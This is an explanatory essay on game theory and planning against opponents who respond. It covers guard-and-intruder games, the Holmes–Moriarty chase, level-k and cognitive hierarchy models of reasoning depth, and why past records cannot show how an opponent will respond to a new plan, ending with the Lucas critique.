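# Anticipating an Opponent's Response to Your Own Response, and Why the Data to Estimate It Are Missing

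## Indifferent systems and opponents who respond

Planning against an opponent means choosing an action whose result depends partly on another party that has its own aims and can take that choice into account. Generals, police forces, poker players and firms that set prices all face this problem. Game theory is the mathematical study of this problem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the theory systematic in a 1944 book, more than two centuries after James Waldegrave discussed a French card game in 1713. *Introduction to the Theory of Games* (McKinsey, 1952), an early textbook from the American research institute RAND, listed economics, statistics and military strategy among the theory's uses, along with chess, bridge and poker.

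Decision theory and game theory both deal with choices under uncertainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes them by where the probabilities come from. A decision theorist takes them as given from outside, as "moves of nature", while a game theorist has to work them out from the reasoning of the other people involved, who are also trying to predict what the player will do.

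### When counting is enough

A farmer who expects rain and brings the hay in early does not change the chance of rain, so a forecaster can compare past forecasts with past weather, correct the method, and expect the correction to hold next week. Similarly, engineers can run several hundred pumps of one make until they break and use the record to estimate how many of the next batch will fail in their first year. Merely planning maintenance does not change how a pump wears. Hard use does wear it out sooner, but engineers can measure the effect of load and include it in the estimate.

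The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* has an example that starts with indifferent hazards and then adds an opponent who responds. A traveller wants to cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second lies under a cliff that sheds large rocks, and cobras live on the third. After watching for a while, the traveller might estimate a 10% chance of a fatal rockfall and a 20% chance of a snakebite. If the safe bridge is a day's hard walk upstream, the traveller only has to decide whether avoiding a 10% risk is worth the walk.

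An armed pursuer on the far bank changes the problem. She will shoot the traveller if she is waiting at the bridge the traveller chooses. The counts of rocks and cobras are as accurate as before, but the first bridge is now safe only if the pursuer is somewhere else. Where she waits depends on where she thinks the traveller will go, so watching the cliff for another month will not help predict it.

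### Three kinds of counterpart

An *indifferent system* is one whose behaviour does not depend on the planner's plan, such as the weather or the cliff above the second bridge. An *opponent* has its own aims, makes choices that affect the planner's result, and can take the planner's choices into account. An opponent need not be hostile. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) use the word for any other agent in the situation, friendly or not.

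Opponents differ in when they respond. An *adaptive opponent* changes behaviour after observing what the planner does. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues mention attackers in wildlife and fishery protection, who change their habits so that guards can't predict them. A poacher who meets rangers on the eastern track three nights in a row and then moves west is adapting, even if he has no theory of how rangers think. Until he notices a new patrol route, it may work about as well as the old records suggested.

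An *anticipating opponent* works out what the planner is likely to do and acts on it before seeing it. The pursuer at the river has to do this because she must pick her bridge before the traveller steps onto one. Military staffs also try to anticipate their enemies. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, describe how US Army planners use action, reaction and counteraction. For each action by either side, the staff looks for a likely reaction, and then for a counteraction that would reduce its effect. For instance, when one unit passes through another's lines to attack, both are exposed to artillery. The planner assumes that an enemy with guns in range will shell the passing unit, and prepares a response in advance.

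A new plan has some time to work before a purely adaptive opponent adjusts to it. But an opponent who anticipates the plan may defeat it the first time it is used, so anyone relying on records would have no earlier failure to learn from. Most human opponents both adapt and anticipate.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a related distinction between two devils, as the historian of science Peter Galison explained to Najafi in *The Ontology of the Enemy*. The Augustinian devil can be nature itself. Its rules are hidden from the scientist, but it cannot change them and is not trying to win. The Manichean devil bluffs and switches strategy in order to win.

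Wiener's own work in the Second World War treated the enemy aeroplane more like an indifferent system. An anti-aircraft shell took up to 20 seconds to reach an aeroplane, so the gunner had to aim at where the plane was going to be. Wiener's predictor estimated that position from the plane's motion over the previous tens of seconds, but he never got it to work more than a couple of seconds ahead. This may have been because a weaving aeroplane's path is hard to extrapolate over 20 seconds, whether or not the pilot is trying to outwit the gun. But a pilot who knew how the gun aimed could have swerved for that reason, and nobody could have predicted the swerve from a statistical summary of his last half-minute of flight.

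### Cases that strain the division

For planning purposes, a hospital should treat bacteria as adaptive opponents rather than as an indifferent system, because its own prescribing changes the population it will have to treat next year. An antibiotic kills the susceptible cells and the resistant ones multiply, so a dose that used to cure an infection stops curing it. Pumps are different because a new batch does not descend from the pumps that survived the last test. Bacteria have no aims and notice nothing, so they are not opponents on a strict reading of the definition, but the hospital should still expect drugs to become less effective the more it uses them.

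Bacteria cannot anticipate, because selection acts only on what has already happened. But where a threat has recurred for long enough, evolution can produce something that looks like foresight. The bookseller Powell's, on its page for the book *The Survival Game*, gives the example of a gazelle that "knows" the cheetah is planning to catch it, through evolution and without conscious awareness. That sort of knowledge would be of little use against a method of hunting that no gazelle had ever faced.

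Drivers who use traffic forecasts have aims, but none of them is trying to defeat the forecaster. Suppose a radio station predicts a jam on the ring road. If enough listeners react by taking the back streets, the ring road stays clear and the back streets fill up. Other listeners may anticipate that reaction and stay on the ring road.

How to classify the crowd also depends on how much the decision-maker can affect it. A traffic authority can shift thousands of cars with one announcement, so it has to consider how drivers will respond. A single driver has so little effect on traffic that she can treat it much as she treats the weather. Economists relied on this simplification for a long time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a firm in a perfectly competitive market, where sellers can enter and leave at no cost, can regard the other firms as passive features of its environment.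 The simplification fails once a few firms are large enough that each has reason to watch the others.

Within a game, a conventional chess program is an anticipating opponent rather than an indifferent system, even though its code is fixed. Its moves depend on the human player's moves, and it picks them by examining the replies open to the other side, several moves deep. It does not adapt from one game to the next, so if it uses no randomness and runs under the same conditions, a player who finds a winning line can play it again and win again.

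Much simpler rules can also stay fixed while responding to the other side. In tit-for-tat, a rule for repeated games between the same players, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as a stationary strategy because the rule never changes with time, yet a player who betrays an opponent using it meets different behaviour from one who cooperates. Tit-for-tat and the chess program each have a constant *response function*, which is the opponent's behaviour under each plan the planner might adopt, not just the one the planner has adopted. Someone who has played only one opening against the program has seen a small part of that function.

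Fixed rules can also look like foresight. Kott and Ownby tested CADET, a program that fills in detailed battle plans for brigade-sized operations. Its rules attach a probable enemy reaction to each action and a counter to each reaction, but it does not search ahead. Nine officers graded plans from CADET and from human staffs across five scenarios without knowing which were which, on scales where 5 meant typical quality for the time. CADET averaged 4.2 and the humans 4.4, a difference well within the noise. Reviewers thought CADET's plans countered enemy actions several moves ahead. Any anticipation came from the experts whose knowledge went into the rules, so the plans would not have anticipated enemy actions outside those rules.

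It is more useful for a planner to ask whether the counterpart's behaviour would change if the plan changed, and how soon, than to ask whether the counterpart has a mind.

### A guard, an intruder and the vocabulary of games

A guard protects a site with two gates, North and South, and can cover only one each night. An intruder tries one gate each night. If both choose the same gate, neither gains or loses anything. Otherwise the intruder gets in, and the guard loses 3 if the intruder entered by North or 1 if by South. The intruder gains whatever the guard loses.

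| | Intruder tries North | Intruder tries South |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard covers North** | guard 0, intruder 0 | guard −1, intruder +1 |
| **Guard covers South** | guard −3, intruder +3 | guard 0, intruder 0 |

The guard and the intruder are the *players*. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good a result is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. The two payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so this is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. Many real conflicts are not zero-sum. For example, if the guard and the intruder might injure each other in a fight, both have a reason to avoid one.

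A *plan*, which game theorists call a strategy, is the full rule that a player will follow. "Cover North every night" is a plan, and so is "cover whichever gate the intruder tried last night". A *randomized plan* leaves the choice to chance, at odds that the player sets, as when a guard tosses a fair coin every evening to choose a gate. The value of such a plan is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The coin-tossing guard is at the wrong gate on half the nights, and so loses an average of 1.5 a night against an intruder who always tries North and 0.5 a night against one who always tries South.

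A *best response* is the plan that does best against a given plan of the other side. If the intruder always tries South, the guard's best response is to cover South every night, but if the guard does that, the intruder's best response is to try North. An *equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each player, in which each plan is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing plans alone. No pair of single-gate plans is an equilibrium, because in every pair either the guard or the intruder would do better by switching gates.

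John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize. Some games have several. In the stag hunt, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as its opening example, two hunters can bring down a deer only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both hunters going after the deer is one equilibrium, and both going after hares is another. Each hunter would rather share the deer, but a hunter who expects the other to go after a hare does best to do the same.

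A *minimax plan* is the plan whose worst possible result is least bad. The worst average loss is 1 a night for a guard who always covers North, 3 for one who always covers South, and 1.5 for one who tosses a coin, so randomizing with badly chosen odds can be worse than not randomizing. The guard can find better odds than the coin's without forecasting what the intruder will do.

*Commitment* means fixing a plan first and letting the opponent see it before they respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the story, which may not be accurate history, that Cortez burned his ships in full view of the Aztecs after landing in Mexico. The Aztecs saw that his soldiers could no longer retreat, so they withdrew. Had he burned the ships in secret, the Aztecs would have had no new reason to withdraw. Commitment does not always help. If a guard commits to watching a single gate,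 an intruder can choose another. If the guard instead commits to choosing a gate at random, the intruder learns the odds but not which gate will be guarded that night.

### Samples and unchanging distributions

A *distribution* lists the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Forecasting from records means estimating a distribution from a *sample*, or set of recorded cases, and assuming that future cases will come from the same distribution. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe the standard textbook setting, a room of slot machines that each pay out according to a fixed distribution. A gambler who keeps trying the machines and records the results will eventually learn which pays best.

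The assumption can also fail with indifferent systems, such as when the climate shifts or a supplier changes the alloy in the pumps. But the rain does not change because somebody has started using the forecast. The assumption can hold with people, too. If the other players have stopped learning and follow a fixed rule, even a randomized one, methods designed for a single learner in a stable environment are sufficient, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out. The problem arises when the players choose their actions based on what has happened so far.

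Suppose first that the two gates face no intruder, only a wind that blows one of them open each night, with the same losses as before if the guard is not there to shut it. Over 100 nights, the wind has opened South 80 times and North 20 times. A guard who always covers North can expect to lose 0.8 a night (80% of 1), and a guard who always covers South can expect to lose 0.6 (20% of 3). South is the better post, and a longer log would make these estimates more precise.

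Suppose the same 100 entries instead record the choices of an intruder who made them while the guard was mostly standing at North. The arithmetic is the same and again favours South, so the guard moves there. An intruder who notices or expected the move tries North every night, and the guard loses 3 a night instead of the 0.6 calculated from the log. With a log of a thousand such nights, the guard would have made the same decision more confidently.

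## Reasoning about an opponent who is reasoning about you

The guard who moves to South after reading the log has considered only what the intruder usually does. This is *first-order anticipation*, in which the planner forecasts the opponent's behaviour as though the planner's own choice did not affect it. In *second-order anticipation*, the planner predicts how the opponent will respond to the plan based on that forecast. If the planner then changes the plan to meet that response, predicting how the opponent will respond to the change is *third-order anticipation*.

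Nothing in this procedure tells the planner where to stop. If the guard starts from the log, with its 80 attempts on South in 100 nights, the reasoning goes like this:

| Order | What the guard expects of the intruder | The guard's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Keeps trying South, as in the log | Cover South |
| Second | Expects the guard at South, so tries North | Cover North |
| Third | Expects the guard to have switched to North, so tries South | Cover South |
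| Fourth | Expects the guard to have switched back to South, so tries North | Cover North |

By the third order of reasoning the guard is back at South, and further reasoning repeats the same cycle. Each answer is correct against an intruder who reasons exactly as the guard supposes, but an intruder who thinks one step further beats it. The guard then loses 3 if the reasoning stopped at South, but only 1 if it stopped at North. Whichever gate the guard chooses, one side would want to switch.

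If both sides only adapt, they go round this circle visibly over several nights, each switching gates after a bad result, whereas players who anticipate can go round it in their heads in one evening. An observer would then find it hard to tell how far a guard at South has reasoned, because the guard may have taken one, three or five steps to get there.

### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote about this circle well before he and von Neumann wrote their book on game theory. In a 1935 article, which David Glasner quotes at length in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (Uneasy Money, 2017), he attacked the assumption that everyone in a market has perfect foresight, meaning that they correctly foresee whatever matters to their plans. Morgenstern thought that only demigods could do this and that the assumption contradicted itself, and he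 used a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story to show the contradiction.

Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. He has seen his enemy Moriarty at the station and expects him to follow in a faster special train, so he gets off at the one stop on the way, Canterbury. Moriarty goes straight through to Dover and misses him. Morgenstern pointed out that a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen Holmes's move and stopped at Canterbury too. But then Holmes would have foreseen that and stayed on to Dover, and Moriarty would have reacted again.

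Morgenstern suggested, perhaps not very seriously, that all this thinking might leave both men unable to act, or that the less intelligent one might surrender at Victoria Station, making the journey unnecessary. His serious conclusion was that only an arbitrary decision could break the chain of reasoning, no matter how much the men knew, and that the other man would then have to foresee that decision too. He expected the problem to be worse in a market, which involves more than two people.

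In their 1944 book, von Neumann and Morgenstern turned the chase into a zero-sum game. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces their numbers, which are payoffs to Moriarty:

| | Holmes goes on to Dover | Holmes leaves at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty stops at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

If the two men get off at the same station, Moriarty kills Holmes and gets 100. If Holmes reaches Dover alone, he escapes abroad and Moriarty loses 50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty continues to Dover, Holmes is alive but still in England, and Moriarty's payoff in the book is 0.

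Suppose Holmes goes on to Dover with probability *p*. Moriarty then gets an average of 100*p* by going to Dover and −50*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 150*p* by stopping at Canterbury. If one of these is larger, Moriarty can do better by choosing that station, so Holmes wants them equal, which happens when *p* is 0.4. Holmes should therefore get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6, and Moriarty gets 40 on average whichever station he picks.

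Let *q* be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. He gets 150*q* − 50 on average if Holmes goes to Dover and 100 − 100*q* if Holmes leaves at Canterbury. These are equal when *q* is 0.6, and the average is again 40. This is the *value* of the game, the average result when both sides follow their equilibrium plans.

With these plans the two men meet 48% of the time. Holmes gets away completely 16% of the time, and in the other 36% he is at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* compares this with both men tossing a fair coin, which would give Holmes a 50% chance of survival instead of 52%. The calculated odds help Holmes more against an opponent who knows which odds he is using. If Moriarty knew that Holmes was tossing a fair coin, he would always go to Dover and get an average payoff of 50.

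The payoffs are a matter of judgement, and many people would not guess the effect of changing them. If a clean escape were worth 100 to Holmes and −100 to Moriarty, Holmes would go to Dover only one time in three, even though he has more to gain there, because Moriarty would go there two times in three. Similarly, in the equilibrium for the two gates, the guard covers North, where a break-in causes the greater loss, three nights in four, and the intruder tries it only one night in four.

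Von Neumann and Morgenstern noticed that Conan Doyle had given each man his more probable choice. In the story, as Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) recounts, Holmes watches the special train pass and remarks, "There are limits, you see, to our friend's intelligence." In a footnote in their book, von Neumann and Morgenstern excuse Conan Doyle for treating a 60% probability as a certainty, but object that Holmes's complete victory is misleading when the odds favour Moriarty. They add that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria.

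Carter objects that nobody can be 48% dead. The 48% describes the risk before the journey, and once both men have chosen, Holmes either lives or dies. The footnote may have been partly a joke, but Carter's objection matters when people judge a plan by how it turned out. If Holmes drew lots, he would have followed the same plan whether he got Dover and died there or got Canterbury and survived.

### How an equilibrium ends the regress

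In an equilibrium, no amount of further anticipation gives any player a reason to change plans. If Moriarty works out that Holmes will leave at Canterbury with probability 0.6, his expected payoff is 40 at either station, so he cannot improve on his own plan. If Holmes realises that Moriarty has worked this out, he has no reason to change his odds either.

This partly answers Morgenstern's puzzle. Drawing lots is an arbitrary act, as he said it would have to be, but it doesn't hurt Holmes if Moriarty foresees it, because Moriarty can foresee only the odds. Glasner points out that if the chase happens once and neither man can randomize, it has no equilibrium, so correct foresight is impossible. But Holmes could randomize fairly easily, even for a single journey, by drawing one of five slips of paper from his hat, three of them marked Canterbury.

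The answer is still odd, because Moriarty gets 40 at either station as long as Holmes keeps to his plan. His own payoffs therefore give him no reason to prefer a 60% chance of Dover to a 10% or 90% chance. The 60% matters only because Holmes could take advantage of any other odds. So the equilibrium gives Moriarty little reason to adopt the right odds in the first place, though he has no reason to abandon them once he has.

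Friedrich Hayek replied to Morgenstern's attack in a 1937 paper that clarified what economists mean by equilibrium. On Glasner's account, Morgenstern had treated correct foresight as the cause of equilibrium, while Hayek treated it as part of the definition. People's expectations about each other are correct in equilibrium by definition, but the definition does not explain how they became correct. Economists can therefore use the concept without assuming that people have superhuman foresight, but it does not help a planner who needs to know whether a particular opponent's expectations are correct.

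Reaching an equilibrium by reasoning alone therefore takes a good deal of shared knowledge. Holmes has to know what each result is worth to Moriarty as well as to himself. He also has to expect Moriarty to reason correctly, and to expect Moriarty to expect the same of him. Game theorists call something *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two strangers on different trains may have little of it. In a zero-sum game, a cautious player can manage without most of this knowledge, because the minimax plan limits the average loss whatever the other side is thinking. But predicting what the other side will do still depends on shared knowledge.

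If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, they all have the same value, and each player can safely choose a plan from any of them. Other games don't work this way. The stag hunt has two equilibria, and one hunter may go after the deer because that equilibrium is better for both, while the other goes after a hare because it is safer. Each follows a plan from an equilibrium, but the first gets nothing. To avoid this, a hunter needs to know which equilibrium the other expects, but that depends on what the other thinks the first hunter expects. This is the same regress as before, and the definition of equilibrium does not resolve it.

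### Guessing two thirds of the average

A guard's choice of gate reveals little about how many steps of reasoning led to it. A game shows this better if each extra step leads to a different answer. In one such game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Alain Ledoux used a version with a much larger range of numbers in 1981, as a tie-breaker for about 4,000 readers of his French magazine *Jeux et Stratégie*.

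The average cannot be more than 100, so two thirds of it cannot be more than 66.7, and there is no point guessing higher. If everyone sees this, the average cannot be more than 66.7, so there is no point guessing above 44.4. If everyone sees that too, the limit falls to 29.6, then to 19.8, and so on towards 0. Everyone guessing 0 is the only equilibrium. Each cut requires one more layer of belief about what the other players believe, so the limit reaches 0 only if the players' rationality is common knowledge.

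*Level-k* models describe people who reason a few steps ahead and stop. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and might pick any number in the range, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is level 1 and guesses 22.2. Level 3 gives 14.8, and even level 10 gives nearly 1. Everyone above level 0 believes they have thought exactly one step further than everyone else, which can't be true of all of them.

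Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 students, who played four rounds for a prize of 20 German marks a round. First-round guesses averaged a little over 36, and nobody guessed 0. Many guesses were close to 33 or 22, the numbers for one and two steps of reasoning. The average was above both because some students guessed much higher, as people choosing roughly at random would. When Nagel changed the target to half the average, first-round guesses averaged only about 27, so the students were clearly paying some attention to the rules.

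Guesses fell from round to round, which could happen even if the students were not reasoning more deeply. If everyone guesses two thirds of the previous round's average, an average of 36 is followed by 24, 16 and then about 11, even though nobody reasons more than one step ahead.

The Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran the game in 2005 with a prize of 5,000 kroner, and 19,196 people took part. The average was about 33, which put the winning number near 22. Many people guessed 33.3, a smaller group guessed 22.2, and a few chose numbers close to 100. Two steps of reasoning therefore led close to the winning number, while anyone who worked out the equilibrium and submitted 0 was far off.

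### Allowing for opponents at several depths

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) drops the assumption that a player who takes *k* steps of reasoning believes everyone else takes exactly *k* − 1. It seems unlikely that someone clever enough to take three steps would believe that everyone else takes exactly two. In the paper's *cognitive hierarchy* model, the player instead expects a mix of people who take anywhere from 0 to *k* − 1 steps. The player is right about how common those groups are relative to one another, but overlooks anyone who takes *k* or more steps.

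The model also needs to say how many people take each number of steps. It uses a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts that depends on a single number, the average. If the average number of steps is τ, the share of people who take *k* steps is e^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!. Camerer and colleagues fitted the model to results from many laboratory games and found that an average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many of them. With that average, the guesses in the two-thirds game come out as follows:

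| Steps taken | Share of players | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The two models first differ for players who take two steps. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one, which are the 22% and 33% in the table rescaled to add up to 100%. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses two thirds of that. With more steps, players' guesses approach 22.3 rather than 0, because these players know how little thought most others have given the problem. The winning number is 22.3 if the population is as the model describes.

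That is very close to the result in *Politiken*, but one match is weak evidence. Groups vary, and Nagel's students guessed somewhat higher in their first round. The better argument for the model is that it explains why equilibrium predicts behaviour badly in some games and well in others.

Equilibrium predicts behavior well in some games, including market entry. In this game, people decide separately whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. In equilibrium, the number who enter is very close to the number the market can support. Camerer and colleagues report the same result in experiments, even when people play only once and have no chance to learn. In their model, people who choose at random overcrowd a small market, but people who think a step or two further expect this and stay out, which brings the total back down. The guessing game has no such correction. Someone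 who expects high guesses does best to guess fairly high too, so a few careless players lead careful ones to guess further from the equilibrium.

Models of this kind still assume that people think strategically and choose best responses, but they drop mutual consistency, the requirement that each player's beliefs match what the others actually do. *Cognitive Hierarchy*, a follow-up paper on the same model, presents it as a way to predict how people play a game once, or how they begin a repeated game, before they have had time to learn their way to an equilibrium. This case is important for a planner whose opponent will meet the plan only once. Researchers have since used large collections of laboratory games to predict human choices in more detail.

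An average of 1.5 steps describes a population, but the guard faces one intruder. It would help if people had a characteristic depth of reasoning that someone could measure in one situation and rely on in another. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* reports an experiment in which the same people played two families of games. The level that best described a person in one family did not predict that person's level in the other. If Ann reasoned further than Bob in the first family, that did not predict which of them would reason further in the second. People's levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other.

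This makes it hard to profile an opponent. A general who learns that the enemy commander thought two moves ahead in the last battle may have learned very little about how far ahead the commander will think in the next one. Part of the difficulty may be that the number of steps of reasoning people take depends on how hard the game is and how clever they believe their opponents to be.

The starting point is also uncertain, and it can change which gate the guard covers even when the depth of reasoning stays the same. In the guessing game it seems natural for level-0 guesses to average 50, the middle of the range, but it is less clear what a level-0 intruder does. If the intruder picks a gate by tossing a coin, the guard loses an average of 0.5 a night by covering North and 1.5 by covering South, so a level-1 guard covers North. If the level-0 intruder instead behaves as in the log, a level-1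 guard does better by covering South.

### The cost of misjudging how far the other side has thought

Suppose that level-0 players do toss a coin. A level-1 intruder tries North, where the average gain is 1.5 instead of 0.5. A level-2 intruder expects to find a level-1 guard at North and so tries South. A level-2 guard is expecting the level-1 intruder and covers North, while a level-3 guard is expecting the level-2 intruder and covers South. The guard's losses are then:

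| | Level-1 intruder (tries North) | Level-2 intruder (tries South) |
|---|---|---|
| **Level-2 guard (covers North)** | 0 | 1 |
| **Level-3 guard (covers South)** | 3 | 0 |

A level-2 guard loses 1 against a level-2 intruder, having thought one step too few. The worst result in the game is a loss of 3, which happens when a level-3 guard thinks one step too many against a level-1 intruder. The guard expects a clever switch to South, but the intruder simply goes for the more valuable gate.

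A guard can allow for intruders who reason to different depths, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. If players average 1.5 steps of reasoning, every guard who takes at least one step covers North, because enough intruders go there and each one who gets in does three times as much damage as one who gets in through South. This avoids the level-3 guard's damaging mistake. But the guard still always stands at the same gate, so an intruder who finds this out can get in through South every night.

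Holmes ran the same risk of thinking too far. If he had ignored Moriarty, he would have stayed on the train to Dover, so Moriarty took one step of reasoning and went to Dover. Holmes took two steps and got off at Canterbury, which kept him alive because he was exactly one step ahead. If he had expected Moriarty to take a third step and wait at Canterbury, he would have taken a fourth and stayed on the train. Moriarty would then have met him at Dover and killed him, just as if Holmes had never thought about Moriarty at all.

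Misjudging an opponent can do harm in either direction, even when the mistake isn't about how deeply the opponent reasons. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020) gives the example of a commander who believes the enemy will attack with a three-to-one advantage. If the enemy is waiting for ten to one, the commander will defend more heavily than necessary. If the enemy is willing to attack at two to one, defences meant to deter an assault will fail.

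Goodman and Lucas tested how much such errors matter in Ground War, a simple computer war game in which two sides move forces around a map. They had two planning programs play against opponents that followed fixed rules, and varied how well each program's model of its opponent matched the actual opponent. One program, a rolling horizon evolutionary algorithm, repeatedly makes random changes to a sequence of moves and keeps the improvements. The other, Monte Carlo tree search, explores many possible continuations of the game and spends more time on the promising ones.

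The evolutionary program was much more sensitive to errors in its model of the opponent. When it faced an unknown opponent and had little computing time, it did better with no explicit model, which meant planning as if the other side would do nothing. The tree search generally benefited even from an inaccurate model. Against an unknown opponent, the tree search did best when it worked out the other side's moves with the same kind of search it used for its own, which amounts to assuming that the opponent thinks in much the same way and about as far ahead. The programs played at roughly the standard of a good novice and had a millisecond or two for each decision, so the ranking might well change with stronger players. Still, the results show that how much a wrong model harms play depends partly on how the planner uses it.

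Goodman and Lucas also describe earlier research on the card game Spades, where a correct model of the opponent gave the best results and a wrong one could lead to major losses. Combining three candidate models was safer against an unknown opponent than relying on one of them. A wrong model occasionally helped because it led the player to make moves that made little sense, which an opponent with a correct model of the player's usual reasoning did not expect.

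## Why records of past play do not show the response to a new plan

A planner who wants a model of a particular opponent will usually start from records of what that opponent has done. The records may be long and accurate and still lack what the planner needs most. The argument runs as follows:

1. To choose between plans, a planner needs to know how the opponent would respond to each of them.
2. The opponent's response may depend on the plan.
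3. Every entry in a record shows a response to whatever plan the planner was following at the time.
4. Nobody has yet followed a new plan, so no entry shows the response to it.

Records alone therefore cannot show that a new plan would do better than the old one. The planner has to assume how the opponent would respond, and the decision may depend more on that assumption than on the number of records.

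In symbols, let *a* be what the opponent does on some occasion, and let *x* be the circumstances that the record describes, such as the weather or the day of the week. Records made under the old plan allow a planner to estimate

P(*a* | *x*, old plan),

which is the probability of *a* in circumstances *x* while the planner follows the old plan. To decide whether to change, the planner needs

P(*a* | *x*, new plan).

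For an indifferent system the two are equal by definition, so the farmer can keep using last year's rainfall figures. For an opponent they might be equal for some pairs of plans, but records made under the old plan can't show that they are. Adding more detail to *x* doesn't help, because the plan was the same in every entry. Analysts often write just P(*a* | *x*), and leaving the plan out of the notation makes it easy to estimate the formula under one plan and use it for another.

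### Two hundred nights at North

Suppose the guard has stood at North for 200 nights and the intruder has got in through South every night, so the guard has lost 1 a night. Any sensible model fitted to this log will predict another attempt at South tomorrow. If the guard assumes this prediction will still hold after the guard moves to South, the guard's expected loss falls to 0.

Two very different intruders could have produced the log. One has a fixed habit of using South, perhaps because he comes by boat and can land only on that side, and he would keep trying South even with the guard standing there. The other looks to see where the guard is and uses the other gate. The guard's loss per night would be:

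| | Guard stays at North | Guard moves to South |
|---|---|---|
| **Intruder of fixed habit** | 1 | 0 |
| **Intruder who watches the guard** | 1 | 3 |

An intruder with fixed habits is a person with aims, but for this decision he can be treated as a system that does not respond to a new plan. The fitted model predicts his behavior correctly, but it is badly wrong about an intruder who watches and adapts.

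More nights at North would not help the guard tell the two intruders apart. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, multiplies the odds of one explanation against another by how many times more probable the evidence is under the first than under the second. While the guard stands at North, both intruders are certain to try South, so each night multiplies the odds by 1. After 200 nights or 2 million, the odds are unchanged. Statisticians say that a quantity is *not identified* when different values of it imply exactly the same data. More of the same data would fix a small sample but not this problem.

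Moving to South has the lower expected loss if the intruder has less than a one-in-three chance of being a watcher, since 3 times one third is 1. But the guard has to estimate that chance from something other than the log.

Much the same problem would remain if the intruder had tried North on 10 of the 200 nights and failed each time. An intruder who tries North one night in twenty out of habit would produce this log, and so would one who watches the guard and occasionally checks whether the guard is still there. The guard could get more informative data by standing at South for a while, but that means taking the risk the guard hoped to assess from the log.

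### When the record covers both options

The guard's log contains no successful attack on North. Even a record with many attacks of every kind can mislead, because the attackers decided who would try what. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show this with invented figures for two types of attack, A and B, where the defender can improve defences against only one.

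| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **All attackers** | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| **Strong attackers** | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| **Weak attackers** | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The defender has only the combined figures for all attackers. In those figures, attack A succeeds about four times as often as attack B, so strengthening the defences against A seems worthwhile even if some attackers then switch to B. The attackers also know which of them are well trained. B succeeds about twice as often as A for well-trained and poorly trained attackers alike. A does better in the combined figures only because well-trained attackers made nearly all the attempts at A and poorly trained attackers made nearly all the attempts at B. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

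Suppose the defender strengthens the defences against A and every attacker switches to B. Based on the combined figures, the defender would expect 11% of the 2,111 attacks to succeed, or about 230, down from 615. But if strong and weak attackers each keep their own success rate at B, about 1,029 attacks would succeed, and strengthening the defences would have raised the success rate from 29% to 49%.

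Even the separate figures may not predict what happens after the switch. The 91% comes from only 11 attempts, and the strong attackers chose when to make them. If B nearly doubled their chance of success, it is odd that they chose A 1,000 times. Perhaps A offered them something that B did not, or perhaps they used B only when a target was exposed, in which case their success rate would fall once they used it for everything. The rates also come from attacks made under the old defences, yet Brown and Cox treat them as fixed.

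### The Lucas critique

Economists who advise governments face the same problem with people who are not hostile. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the large statistical models of the time could not show the effects of a change in policy, however well they forecast. The equations in these models summarise how households and firms behave, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so if the policy changes, the equations change too. Economists now call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

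Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, illustrate this with a peasant and a dictator. The peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and grow 4 units. The dictator announces a tax rule before the peasant decides, and keeps to it. Under the rule in force, she takes 1 unit in peacetime and all 4 if there is war, which happens half the time and always after planting. Planting gives the peasant an average of 1.5, so he plants, and the dictator collects an average of 2.5.

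After some years an adviser examines the accounts. Revenue was 1 whenever the tax was low and 4 whenever it was high, so the adviser recommends a high tax every year. The peasant hears of the new rule and eats the seed, so revenue falls to 0.

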